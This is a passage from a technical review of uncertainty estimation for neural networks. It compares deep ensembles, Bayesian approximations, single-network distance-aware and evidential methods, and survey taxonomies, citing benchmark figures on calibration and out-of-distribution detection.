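*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a simpler procedure as an alternative to Bayesian methods. The procedure trains several networks on the same data in the ordinary way, each from different random initial weights, and averages their predictions. Five networks need five times as much computation and storage as one, though they can train in parallel. The method does not account for the other plausible weight settings around each solution. It also counts every network equally, and nothing ensures that training runs end in different regions in proportion to the posterior probability of those regions.

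Despite these gaps, Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard because they have consistently outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) suggests that ensembles do better because separate training runs reach solutions that make different predictions, while methods that need less compute stay near one solution.

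Fort and colleagues tested this by saving copies of a network during training. Copies from the same run made mostly the same predictions, while networks trained from different random starts disagreed much more. They then generated variants of a trained network in four ways, using dropout, sampling from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights from late in training, and moving the weights in random directions. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's, even when their weights were far from the original weights.

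Networks trained on CIFAR-10 should disagree about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the dataset's ten classes. Fort and colleagues measured this disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is proportional to the epistemic term in the entropy decomposition. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random steps, 0.153 for copies from one run, 0.087 for a Gaussian that included correlations between weights, and 0.034 for a Gaussian that treated the weights as independent.

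High disagreement alone proves little, since networks that guess at random also disagree. Fort and colleagues therefore compared disagreement with accuracy, and independent training runs offered a better combination of the two than the variants did. Their advantage grew with harder problems and more powerful networks. The experiment was limited because the variants were stand-ins built around ordinary solutions, not networks trained with methods such as Bayes by Backprop.

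Gillis and Trappenberg also report work by Wilson and Izmailov (2020) that fits this explanation. Wilson and Izmailov argued that an ensemble itself approximates the Bayesian integral, with one sample from each of several peaks. They also ran SWAG around several independently trained networks, which closed much of the gap between SWAG and deep ensembles.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further and argues that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging. The argument depends on empirical Bayes, which uses the data to choose the prior. This may settle whether ensembles count as Bayesian, but it gives no further reason to trust disagreement among their members as a measure of uncertainty, because a prior learned from the training data adds no information about situations missing from that data.

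### How close the approximations come

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC samples as a reference to check how well methods that need less compute reproduce the Bayesian prediction. They tested the methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on versions corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. "Same answer" in the table is the share of images on which a method chooses the same class as HMC. "Distance" is the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it measures how consistent HMC is between chains.

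| Method | Accuracy | Same answer | Distance | Accuracy, corrupted | Same answer, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |

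The deep ensemble was closer to the reference than variational inference was, although only variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues also write that the ensemble was closer than SGLD for ordinary images, but their figures show it was slightly farther away. The ensemble had 50 members, ten times the usual number, so a typical ensemble might not do as well.

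The HMC chains also suggest that the peaks may not all be separate. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet the predictions from one chain were nearly as varied as those from several. At least some connected regions of the posterior must therefore contain networks that behave differently. Fort and colleagues found something similar when they traced a path of low loss between two solutions, along which accuracy stayed almost constant while the predictions changed. Methods that need less computation may be limited less by high barriers around a single peak than by sampling only a small, simply shaped part of a large, irregular region.

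The results on corrupted images matter most for the safety argument. HMC had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones it was 6 points less accurate than the ensemble and no better than a single network. Some SGLD variants that matched HMC more closely were also less accurate on corrupted images than plain SGLD. A plausible reason is that the posterior ranks networks only by the prior and by how well they fit the training images, and neither favors a network that stays accurate on blurred images.

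HMC was somewhat better than the ensemble at recognizing unfamiliar images. The AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For house numbers, it was 0.88 with HMC and 0.85 with the ensemble. But a more faithful posterior does not guarantee premise 3, that the estimate remains trustworthy on inputs unlike the training data. This evidence comes from a small network trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

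### Whether a larger network would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked what an ensemble provides that a single, larger network does not. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). Lower scores are better. The ensemble and the single network both scored 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set on which networks are less accurate.

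They also helped on the same images. Abe and colleagues calculated, image by image, how much each option improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as one would expect from two ensembles of equal quality.

The Brier score makes the role of disagreement exact:

$$\text{score of the ensemble} = \text{average score of the members} - \text{variance of their predictions}$$

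If two models in a two-class problem give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Their averaged prediction, 0.7, scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of the models' predictions, summed over both classes, which measures their disagreement. A larger network improves on much the same images, so Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement mostly indicates where more capacity would help.

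Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagreed more, on average, on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images on which the members were equally unsure individually, disagreement was almost the same for both groups. A measure of ignorance should have been higher for the shifted images, and they show that exact Bayesian inference does behave that way in a case where they can compute it. The shifted images mostly showed the same classes as the training data, however, so the result is weaker evidence about objects the networks have never seen.

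Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because designing one large network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. Their results weaken the narrower claim that the variety of an ensemble's predictions gives it protection no single network could have. A safety case that needs only a good estimate of total uncertainty could use either an ensemble or a single network that matches it.

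### Calibrating the members or the average

Averaging predictions usually makes an ensemble less confident than its members. The top probability of the average can never exceed the average of the members' top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members choose different classes. The lower confidence improves calibration if the members are overconfident and worsens it if they are not.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020) demonstrated both cases on CIFAR-100 in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Individual networks were overconfident, with an ECE of 9.8%, and averaging their predictions lowered the ECE to 5.9%. They then calibrated each network separately by temperature scaling, which divides its logits by a constant chosen on held-out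 data. The individual networks' ECE fell to 2.1%, but the ECE of their averaged predictions rose to 13.2%.

The accuracy figures explain much of this. The members were right 70.8% of the time, so once calibrated, their average confidence was about 71%. Averaging their predictions could not raise that confidence, but the ensemble was right 78.4% of the time, so its average confidence was at least 7 points below its accuracy. The remedy is to average first and then calibrate the result, which gave an ECE of 3.4%.

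One test used noisy images and networks trained on only 1,000 examples and on blends of pairs of images. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.6% for individual networks, 15.1% for the plain ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble calibrated after averaging. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes that the final prediction is what needs calibrating.

An ensemble's probabilities therefore need to be checked against premise 2, that the value of the estimate has a known meaning, even if every member has passed the same check. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but with an underconfident ensemble, a rule that sends every case below 90% to a person would also send many correct answers.

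### Members that barely differ

The cost of ensembles has led researchers to look for cheaper imitations. BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix $W$ for each layer and gives each member $i$ two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own matrix is

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

which means that the member multiplies the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of $W$ by the $a$-th number in $r_i$ and the $b$-th number in $s_i$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, whereas BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. All the members can also process an input together in one batch.

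Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that its members were almost identical. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members:

| Method | Ordinary images | Heavily corrupted images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
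| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's ECE on ordinary images was 3.2%, close to the 3.4% of a single network, while the deep ensemble's was 0.7%. Its AUROC for recognizing house numbers was 0.888, against 0.893 for the single network and 0.924 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the weights of BatchEnsemble's members pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

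Zamyatin and colleagues also argue mathematically that the combinations of members BatchEnsemble can represent are a vanishingly small part of those that separate networks can represent. This alone is weak evidence, since a small set could still contain very different functions. The measurements are stronger evidence, although they come from smaller networks and far shorter training than the original BatchEnsemble work, which reported better results. Zamyatin and colleagues largely attribute the difference in results to scale. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports no benefit from initial values designed to make the members more diverse, so starting them further apart may not be enough to fix the problem.

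### Disagreement in larger models

Even separately trained networks may disagree less as they grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a simple statistical case in which each "model" is the average of many networks. As more networks are included in each average, the averages converge and the disagreement between them vanishes, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups of increasing size and found that disagreement between the groups on house-number images, measured by mutual information, fell. The groups also became slightly worse at detecting that those images were unfamiliar.

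Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such an average, because its layers sum over many internal units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. It also fell on pictures of clothing, even though none of the networks had been trained on clothing. Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by learning which rows and columns of its weights to keep. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. Kirsch acknowledges that this result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

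Although the values fell, the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly as the networks became wider, so the ordering that premise 1 requires could still hold. It may not hold everywhere, since Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at recognizing unfamiliar images. The falling values are a bigger problem for premise 2, because an operator who chose a threshold of, say, 0.3 bits for a small model and kept it for a larger one could miss unfamiliar inputs that it would have caught with the small model.

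For very large models, the more immediate obstacle is money. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a fivefold overhead can be prohibitive when even one training run is expensive. Abe and colleagues' results also give developers with large budgets less reason to split them among several networks, since one larger network may deliver most of the same benefit. However, Abe and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

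Kirsch tried to get several predictions from each trained image model without retraining it. These models normally average the information from different parts of an image before choosing a class. Removing that step gives a separate prediction for each part, and the disagreement between these predictions can serve as an uncertainty estimate. For one family of models, rejecting images based on this disagreement gave higher accuracy on the rest than rejecting them based on the original model's entropy, but calibration got worse. After temperature scaling, the advantage remained only among the images with low uncertainty. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". A developer who can train only one network therefore has no established substitute for the disagreement between separately trained networks.

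## Estimates from a single network: last-layer, distance-based and evidential methods

An ensemble of five networks needs five passes for every prediction. If each pass takes 30 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, a car traveling at 33 meters per second covers about 1 meter during one pass, 5 meters during five and 30 meters during thirty. Running the passes in parallel avoids the delay but may need more processors and memory than the vehicle has. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reports that SWAG, with its recommended 30 samples, took more than ten times as long to make predictions as a single network.

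Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate uncertainty from one pass through one network. Some methods treat only the weights of the final layer as uncertain, some measure how far an input lies from the training examples, and some train the network to output its own uncertainty.

### A Gaussian around the last layer

Ordinary training stops at a setting of the weights, $\hat{w}$, where the loss is close to a minimum. The Laplace approximation uses the shape of the loss around that point to estimate how precisely the training data determine the weights. If a small change to a weight makes the loss much worse, the data determine that weight closely. If the loss hardly changes, many other values are almost as plausible. The method measures this curvature with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and approximates the posterior by a Gaussian:

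$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(w;\, \hat{w},\, H^{-1})$$

The loss here is summed over all training examples and includes a penalty on large weights, which acts as the prior. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 25 million weights would need more than 600 trillion entries. The last-layer version applies the method only to the final layer's weight matrix and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Those layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features, which the final layer multiplies by its weight matrix to produce the logits. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the Hessian for this layer alone would still have about 4 trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues recommend an approximation that builds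 this Hessian from two smaller matrices with about 5 million entries in total.

For a new input in a two-class problem, the uncertain weights give the logit a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$. A standard formula turns these into a probability without any sampling:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

A logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 if its variance is 0, 0.92 if it is 4 and 0.79 if it is 20. The predicted class stays the same. Anyone with a trained network and its training data can add this step, and it takes hardly any extra time.

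Daxberger and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images from other datasets. The ordinary network's average confidence on these unfamiliar images was 76%. The default last-layer method lowered it to 69%, and a variant chosen for its robustness to distribution shift lowered it to 56%. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones barely changed, from 0.921 to 0.922 with the default method and 0.924 with the variant, while a deep ensemble reached 0.940. The method lowered the network's confidence in all its answers but left their ranking by confidence almost unchanged, so it supports premise 2 more than premise 1. In tests with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals, the last-layer method was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling, which needs only one extra constant.

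Gillis and Trappenberg credit last-layer Bayesian methods with fixing the overconfidence of common networks far from the training data. These methods limit confidence but do not necessarily lower it. Suppose an input moves so far from the data that its features grow tenfold. The mean logit then grows tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. If both start at 4, an ordinary network's confidence rises from 0.98 to almost 1. With the Laplace approximation, it rises from 0.92 to 0.96 and can go no higher however far the input moves, so an operator who accepts every answer above 95% confidence would still accept this one.

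### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

The last-layer method also gives two inputs the same estimate whenever their features are the same. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain how this can hide an unfamiliar input. Training doesn't reward a classifier for keeping information that doesn't help separate its classes. A network that tells cats from dogs by their ears might therefore discard everything about wings and beaks, and produce almost the same features for a bird as for a dog. This is called feature collapse, and no calculation on the features can recover the discarded information.

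Distance-aware methods try to prevent feature collapse by making distances between features reflect distances between inputs. Their usual tool is spectral normalization. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the distance between two points, and spectral normalization scales the matrix down until that factor is below a chosen limit $c$. This alone would not stop collapse, since a matrix of zeros passes the test and sends every input to the same place. It works together with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, then

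$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in an input from causing large changes in its features. With $c = 0.5$, two points at a distance of 1 stay at least 0.5 apart after one layer. After ten layers the guaranteed distance is only about 0.001, so in a deep network the lower bound guarantees little more than that different inputs don't collapse to exactly the same features.

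SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Its variance is small near the training examples. Far from them, the mean logit returns to zero, so a two-class prediction returns to 50/50 rather than stopping at a cap. Prediction takes one pass through the network plus a short calculation of the variance. According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on the method, SNGP's probabilities reflect both the distance to the decision boundary and the distance to the training data. This addresses Varshney's worry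 that an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on the decision boundary even where no data determined the boundary's position.

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, learns a center for each class in feature space. An input whose features lie at distance $d_k$ from the center of class $k$ gets the score

$$K_k = \exp\left(-\frac{d_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a length scale that the designer sets. If $\sigma$ is 1, a distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.88 and a distance of 3 gives 0.01. The scores do not have to add up to one, so an input far from every center scores low for all classes, which softmax cannot express. To avoid feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss when the features respond too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the method,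 tested it on points forming two interlocking crescents. DUQ became uncertain away from the crescents, while a deep ensemble did not estimate its uncertainty well there. A version of the penalty that punished only oversensitivity was significantly worse.

DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), leaves the softmax layer in place. After training with spectral normalization, it fits a Gaussian to the features $z$ of each class and adds these up, with each class $y$ weighted by its share of the training examples:

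$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y)$$

A low density means that the input is unlike the training data, so the prediction should not be trusted. If the density is high, the softmax entropy is used to estimate noise. In the original experiments, DDU performed about as well as deep ensembles.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and DDU in the top tier for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls their epistemic estimates high-quality. Premise 1 asks for something else, because an unusual input can be easy and an ordinary one hard. Postels and colleagues measured how well each estimate separates right answers from wrong ones as conditions get worse. They used CIFAR images and street photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, and simulated drives in which the sun sets and the rain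 gets heavier. For the street scenes and the drives, the network labels every pixel. The values are AUROCs, and 0.5 is chance:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Simulated drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
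| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, because it tested the density alone and DDU's designers meant it to be used with the softmax entropy. But the simulated drives include both daylight scenes like the training data and dark, wet ones, and a measure of familiarity should help most with such a mix. DDU did slightly worse than random guessing on these drives. Postels and colleagues suggest that features contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to whether the answer is right. They advise against relying on distance or density alone when an operator needs to know how trustworthy a prediction is.

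SNGP did better, and it was the only distance-aware method tested that derives its uncertainty from the predictive distribution. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed softmax entropy, although the two performed equally well on the simulated drives.

The cause of DUQ's training failures is disputed. Postels and colleagues blame class centers that become noisy when each class has few examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same trouble with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the gradient penalty. In that paper's experiments, DUQ did train after a switch to spectral normalization, with pretrained features and carefully chosen settings. On house numbers, it then scored 88.7 ± 6.3 for recognizing unfamiliar images, against 89.6 ± 1.6 for DDU, so its average was close to DDU's but its results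 varied much more between runs. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to decide which CIFAR-10 images to label next, and DUQ did nearly as well as the ensembles with only one model.

The practical benefit of preventing feature collapse is less clear than the theory suggests. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that distance bounds reduced collapse and helped detect unfamiliar inputs on simple datasets, but brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or tissue slides. The bounds also made predictions less accurate under distribution shift. A network that must preserve distances must also preserve features irrelevant to its task, such as the color of a handwritten digit, and can learn misleading associations with them. Postels and colleagues found no clear tendency for stronger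 bounds to give better estimates, perhaps because distances between pixel values mean little. Moving a photograph a few pixels sideways can change almost every value without changing what it shows.

### A Dirichlet distribution as the output

Evidential methods ask the network for its epistemic uncertainty directly. Instead of one predictive distribution, the network outputs a distribution over predictive distributions, usually a Dirichlet distribution. For three classes this has three positive parameters, and the density it gives to the probabilities $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$ is proportional to

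$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\, p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\, p_3^{\alpha_3-1}$$

The average prediction for class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. One can think of the parameters as counts of examples, with everything above 1 counting as evidence for a class. With (1,1,1) the density is the same everywhere, so the network has no evidence and regards every predictive distribution as equally plausible. With (10,1,1) it has nine units of evidence for the first class. The entropy decomposition gives these values in bits:

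| Parameters | Average prediction | Sum | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 30 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.05 |

A softmax output could not distinguish (1,1,1) from (10,10,10), because both give the same average prediction. The Dirichlet parameters show that the network has no evidence in the first case and plenty of evidence in the second that the three classes are equally likely. The decomposition still assigns most of the uncertainty of (1,1,1) to noise, as Wimmer and colleagues objected. Many evidential methods use the sum of the parameters instead.

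Methods differ in how they train a network to output little evidence when it should. Evidential deep learning (Sensoy and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty that pulls every output toward (1,1,1), so that the network outputs evidence only where this improves the fit. Prior networks (Malinin and Gales, 2018) are also trained on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar, with a flat Dirichlet as the target, so designers have to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Posterior networks (2020) avoid this guess by estimating the density of each class in feature space and converting it into counts, so that an input far from all the training examples gets almost no evidence.

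### What determines the amount of evidence

One objection to these methods is that the training data contain no correct value for epistemic uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A learner can estimate the 0.7 from enough tosses, and a suitable loss rewards it for predicting that value. But the tosses can't show how unsure the learner should be about the 0.7, because epistemic uncertainty describes the learner's own state of knowledge.

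Without a penalty, training with the usual loss functions doesn't produce a sensible amount of evidence. Some methods compute the loss for each predictive distribution and average it over the Dirichlet. With the Brier score, this average equals the score of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, by the same identity that applies to ensembles. The best output therefore has no spread. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it is complete certainty that the probability is 0.7, the same as after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Other methods average the predictions first and then compute the loss. Dirichlet parameters of (10,1,1) and (100,10,10) then have the same loss because they have the same mean, so the data can't determine whether the parameters should sum to 12 or 120.

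Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues observed both effects in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), where they trained 40 small networks on the same 1,000 examples. With the averaged loss, the reported evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the loss of the average, networks that differed only in their random starting weights reported very different amounts of evidence.

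The penalty toward (1,1,1) stabilizes training, but the resulting uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength $\lambda$, which the designer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the uncertainty of the best output on a scale from 0 to about 10. It was 0 for a $\lambda$ of 0.00001, 4.9 for 0.1, 6.4 for 1 and 8.2 for 10. For the larger values of $\lambda$, the uncertainty fell as the number of tosses grew. But 100 tosses with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave the same figure, 6.53, as 10,000 tosses with a $\lambda$ of 10. An operator who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the learner has a little data or a lot, so premise 2 fails.

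Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training set as a whole. To test whether any budget gives the right spread, they retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets and used the variation in its predictions as the reference. They prove that an evidential network will sometimes differ from this reference, but the theorem is weak because it guarantees only that some penalty strength gives the wrong spread for some input. Their simulation is more persuasive, because the mismatch persisted for penalties from 0.001 to 0.5 and was large where the training set had no examples.

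Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the epistemic estimate does not vanish even with infinite data. They propose including uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the estimates but requires extra computation that evidential methods were meant to avoid. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds spectral normalization and a density estimate in feature space, much as DDU does. These additions provide a basis for assigning less evidence to unfamiliar inputs, but they do not establish what a given amount of evidence means. A 2025 method by Yoon and Kim, listed by Gillis and Trappenberg, replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible family of distributions. This change alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because the proofs by Bengs and colleagues hold for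 any distribution over predictions.

### Using only the order

Jürgens and colleagues accept a limited defense of evidential methods, which is that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they score higher than familiar ones. They suspect that the scores roughly estimate density in feature space, which would explain the good results in detection tests. Jiménez and colleagues likewise describe the estimates as meaningful only in a relative sense. An operator can use the ranking by sending the most uncertain 5% of cases to a person, or by choosing a threshold on held-out data. The threshold would need to be chosen again after retraining with a different penalty.

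This defense depends on the ranking being good, and the larger tests are discouraging. Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. When the model could decline its most uncertain cases, evidential deep learning and posterior networks were consistently worse than one ordinary network using its own predictive distribution. They were also among the worst at detecting that photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals fell outside the training classes. In tests by Postels and colleagues, a posterior network separated right from wrong answers about as well as softmax entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.784 against 0.782) and less well on CIFAR-100 (0.743 against 0.762). Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images was 52%, against 61% for the ordinary network. Postels and colleagues note that its density estimate requires a feature space of at most ten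 dimensions, which may be too small to separate 100 classes, let alone 1,000.

Results also depend on the underlying network. Gawlikowski and colleagues warn that single-network methods can be very sensitive to the network's architecture and training. Charpentier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a later version of the posterior network and with DUE, a relative of SNGP. The posterior network's epistemic score for recognizing unfamiliar images rose from 81.8 with an 18-layer network to 89.1 with a 50-layer one and 90.2 with a transformer. DUE's score changed much less, from 88.0 to 90.2 and 89.9, so its clear lead on the smallest network disappeared on the largest. Pretraining mattered even more. With the 50-layer network, the posterior network scored 89.1 after pretraining on ImageNet but 76.9 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 alone. A developer who picks a method for its published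 score has little reason to expect the same result with a different network or different pretraining.

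## How the surveys classify and judge the methods

A developer choosing among dozens of methods will probably start with a survey, and surveys often begin with the safety argument. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, for example, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) expect a diagnostic network to refer its uncertain cases to a medical expert. How far a survey can support such expectations depends on how it groups the methods and on the evidence behind its ratings.

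### Four ways of sorting the methods

*A Review of Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, by Abdar and colleagues (2021), is a broad catalog of techniques, applications and open challenges. Gawlikowski and colleagues credit it with an extensive list of references for different fields of application. A later survey by He and colleagues says that it does not compare the methods' advantages and disadvantages. Gillis and Trappenberg, also writing later, make the milder criticism that it offers "limited head-to-head comparison". Both groups were explaining why the field needed another survey, so they had a reason to stress the gap. If they are right, a developer can use the catalog to find out which methods exist but will get little help in choosing one.

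Gawlikowski and colleagues sort the methods into four groups by the number of networks used and whether a network always gives the same output for the same input. The groups are single deterministic networks, Bayesian methods, ensembles and test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of an input, such as flipped or cropped versions of a photograph, and uses the variation in its answers as a measure of uncertainty.

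He and colleagues group methods by whether they address uncertainty from the model's ignorance, from noise in the data, or from both. Gillis and Trappenberg place methods on a grid with two axes. The first is how a method produces its spread of predictions, which can come from separately trained ensemble members, random samples of the weights, or a formula. The second is how much of the network varies, which can be all of it, only the last layer, or none of it.

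The same method can therefore have quite different neighbors in each survey:

| Method | Gawlikowski and colleagues | He and colleagues | Gillis and Trappenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian | Model; also both | Random samples, full network |
| Deep ensemble | Ensemble | Model; also both | Separate members, full network |
| Evidential deep learning | Single deterministic | Both | Formula, single network |
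| Test-time augmentation | Its own group | No group | No group |

Sorting by network type makes it easy to see what a developer would have to build, but it groups methods that need very different amounts of computation. Gawlikowski and colleagues rate the training effort of Bayesian methods as "high", although that group includes both Monte Carlo dropout, which adds little or no training, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is extremely compute-intensive. They state in their table of properties that the "high" and "low" labels reflect the general idea behind each group, so the labels are not measurements.

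He and colleagues object that the survey by Gawlikowski and colleagues does not connect types of network with types of uncertainty. This is a little harsh, because the survey lists five causes of uncertainty: changing real-world conditions, measurement error, a poorly chosen network structure, errors in training, and inputs from outside the task. It assigns measurement error to the data and the other four to the model. However, it does not use this list to sort the methods.

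Sorting methods by the source of uncertainty is useful because a team whose main problem is noisy sensors may want a different method from a team with too few examples. But most methods fit more than one group. He and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian networks and ensembles can capture both kinds of uncertainty "with minor modification", and they list the original deep-ensemble paper under model uncertainty and again under both. The scheme also depends on the two kinds being separable in practice, yet when Mucsányi and colleagues ran tests on ImageNet, the two estimates from the usual decomposition ranked images in nearly the same order.

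The definition has another problem. He et al. describe model uncertainty as reducible with more training data, but they count the choice of network design among its causes, and more data will not fix a network that is too small.

He and colleagues compare the methods' strengths and weaknesses, a comparison they find missing in Abdar and colleagues' review, but they do so only in short verbal entries. For instance, they call distance-aware networks "simple and efficient" but note that distances between features may not reflect real similarity. The entries have no common scale and do not always agree with the text. In one table, they call variational inference and the Laplace approximation practically efficient for large models, but in the summary beside it they write that Bayesian networks usually require too much computation for practical use.

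Gillis and Trappenberg's grid is most useful for understanding how much a method needs in computing resources, which generally increases with the number of separate members and the share of the network that varies. It is a weaker guide to quality. They write that the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from methods with separate members and a fully varying network. That group includes deep ensembles, but also BatchEnsemble, whose members Zamyatin and colleagues found to be almost identical. Quality depends on whether the members make different predictions, which a method's position in the grid does not show.

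They also separate the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarizes it, such as entropy or mutual information. In principle, a developer can combine any measure with any method that yields several predictions. A poor result may therefore come from the measure rather than the method, which the other surveys' groupings make harder to notice.

### Ratings and the evidence behind them

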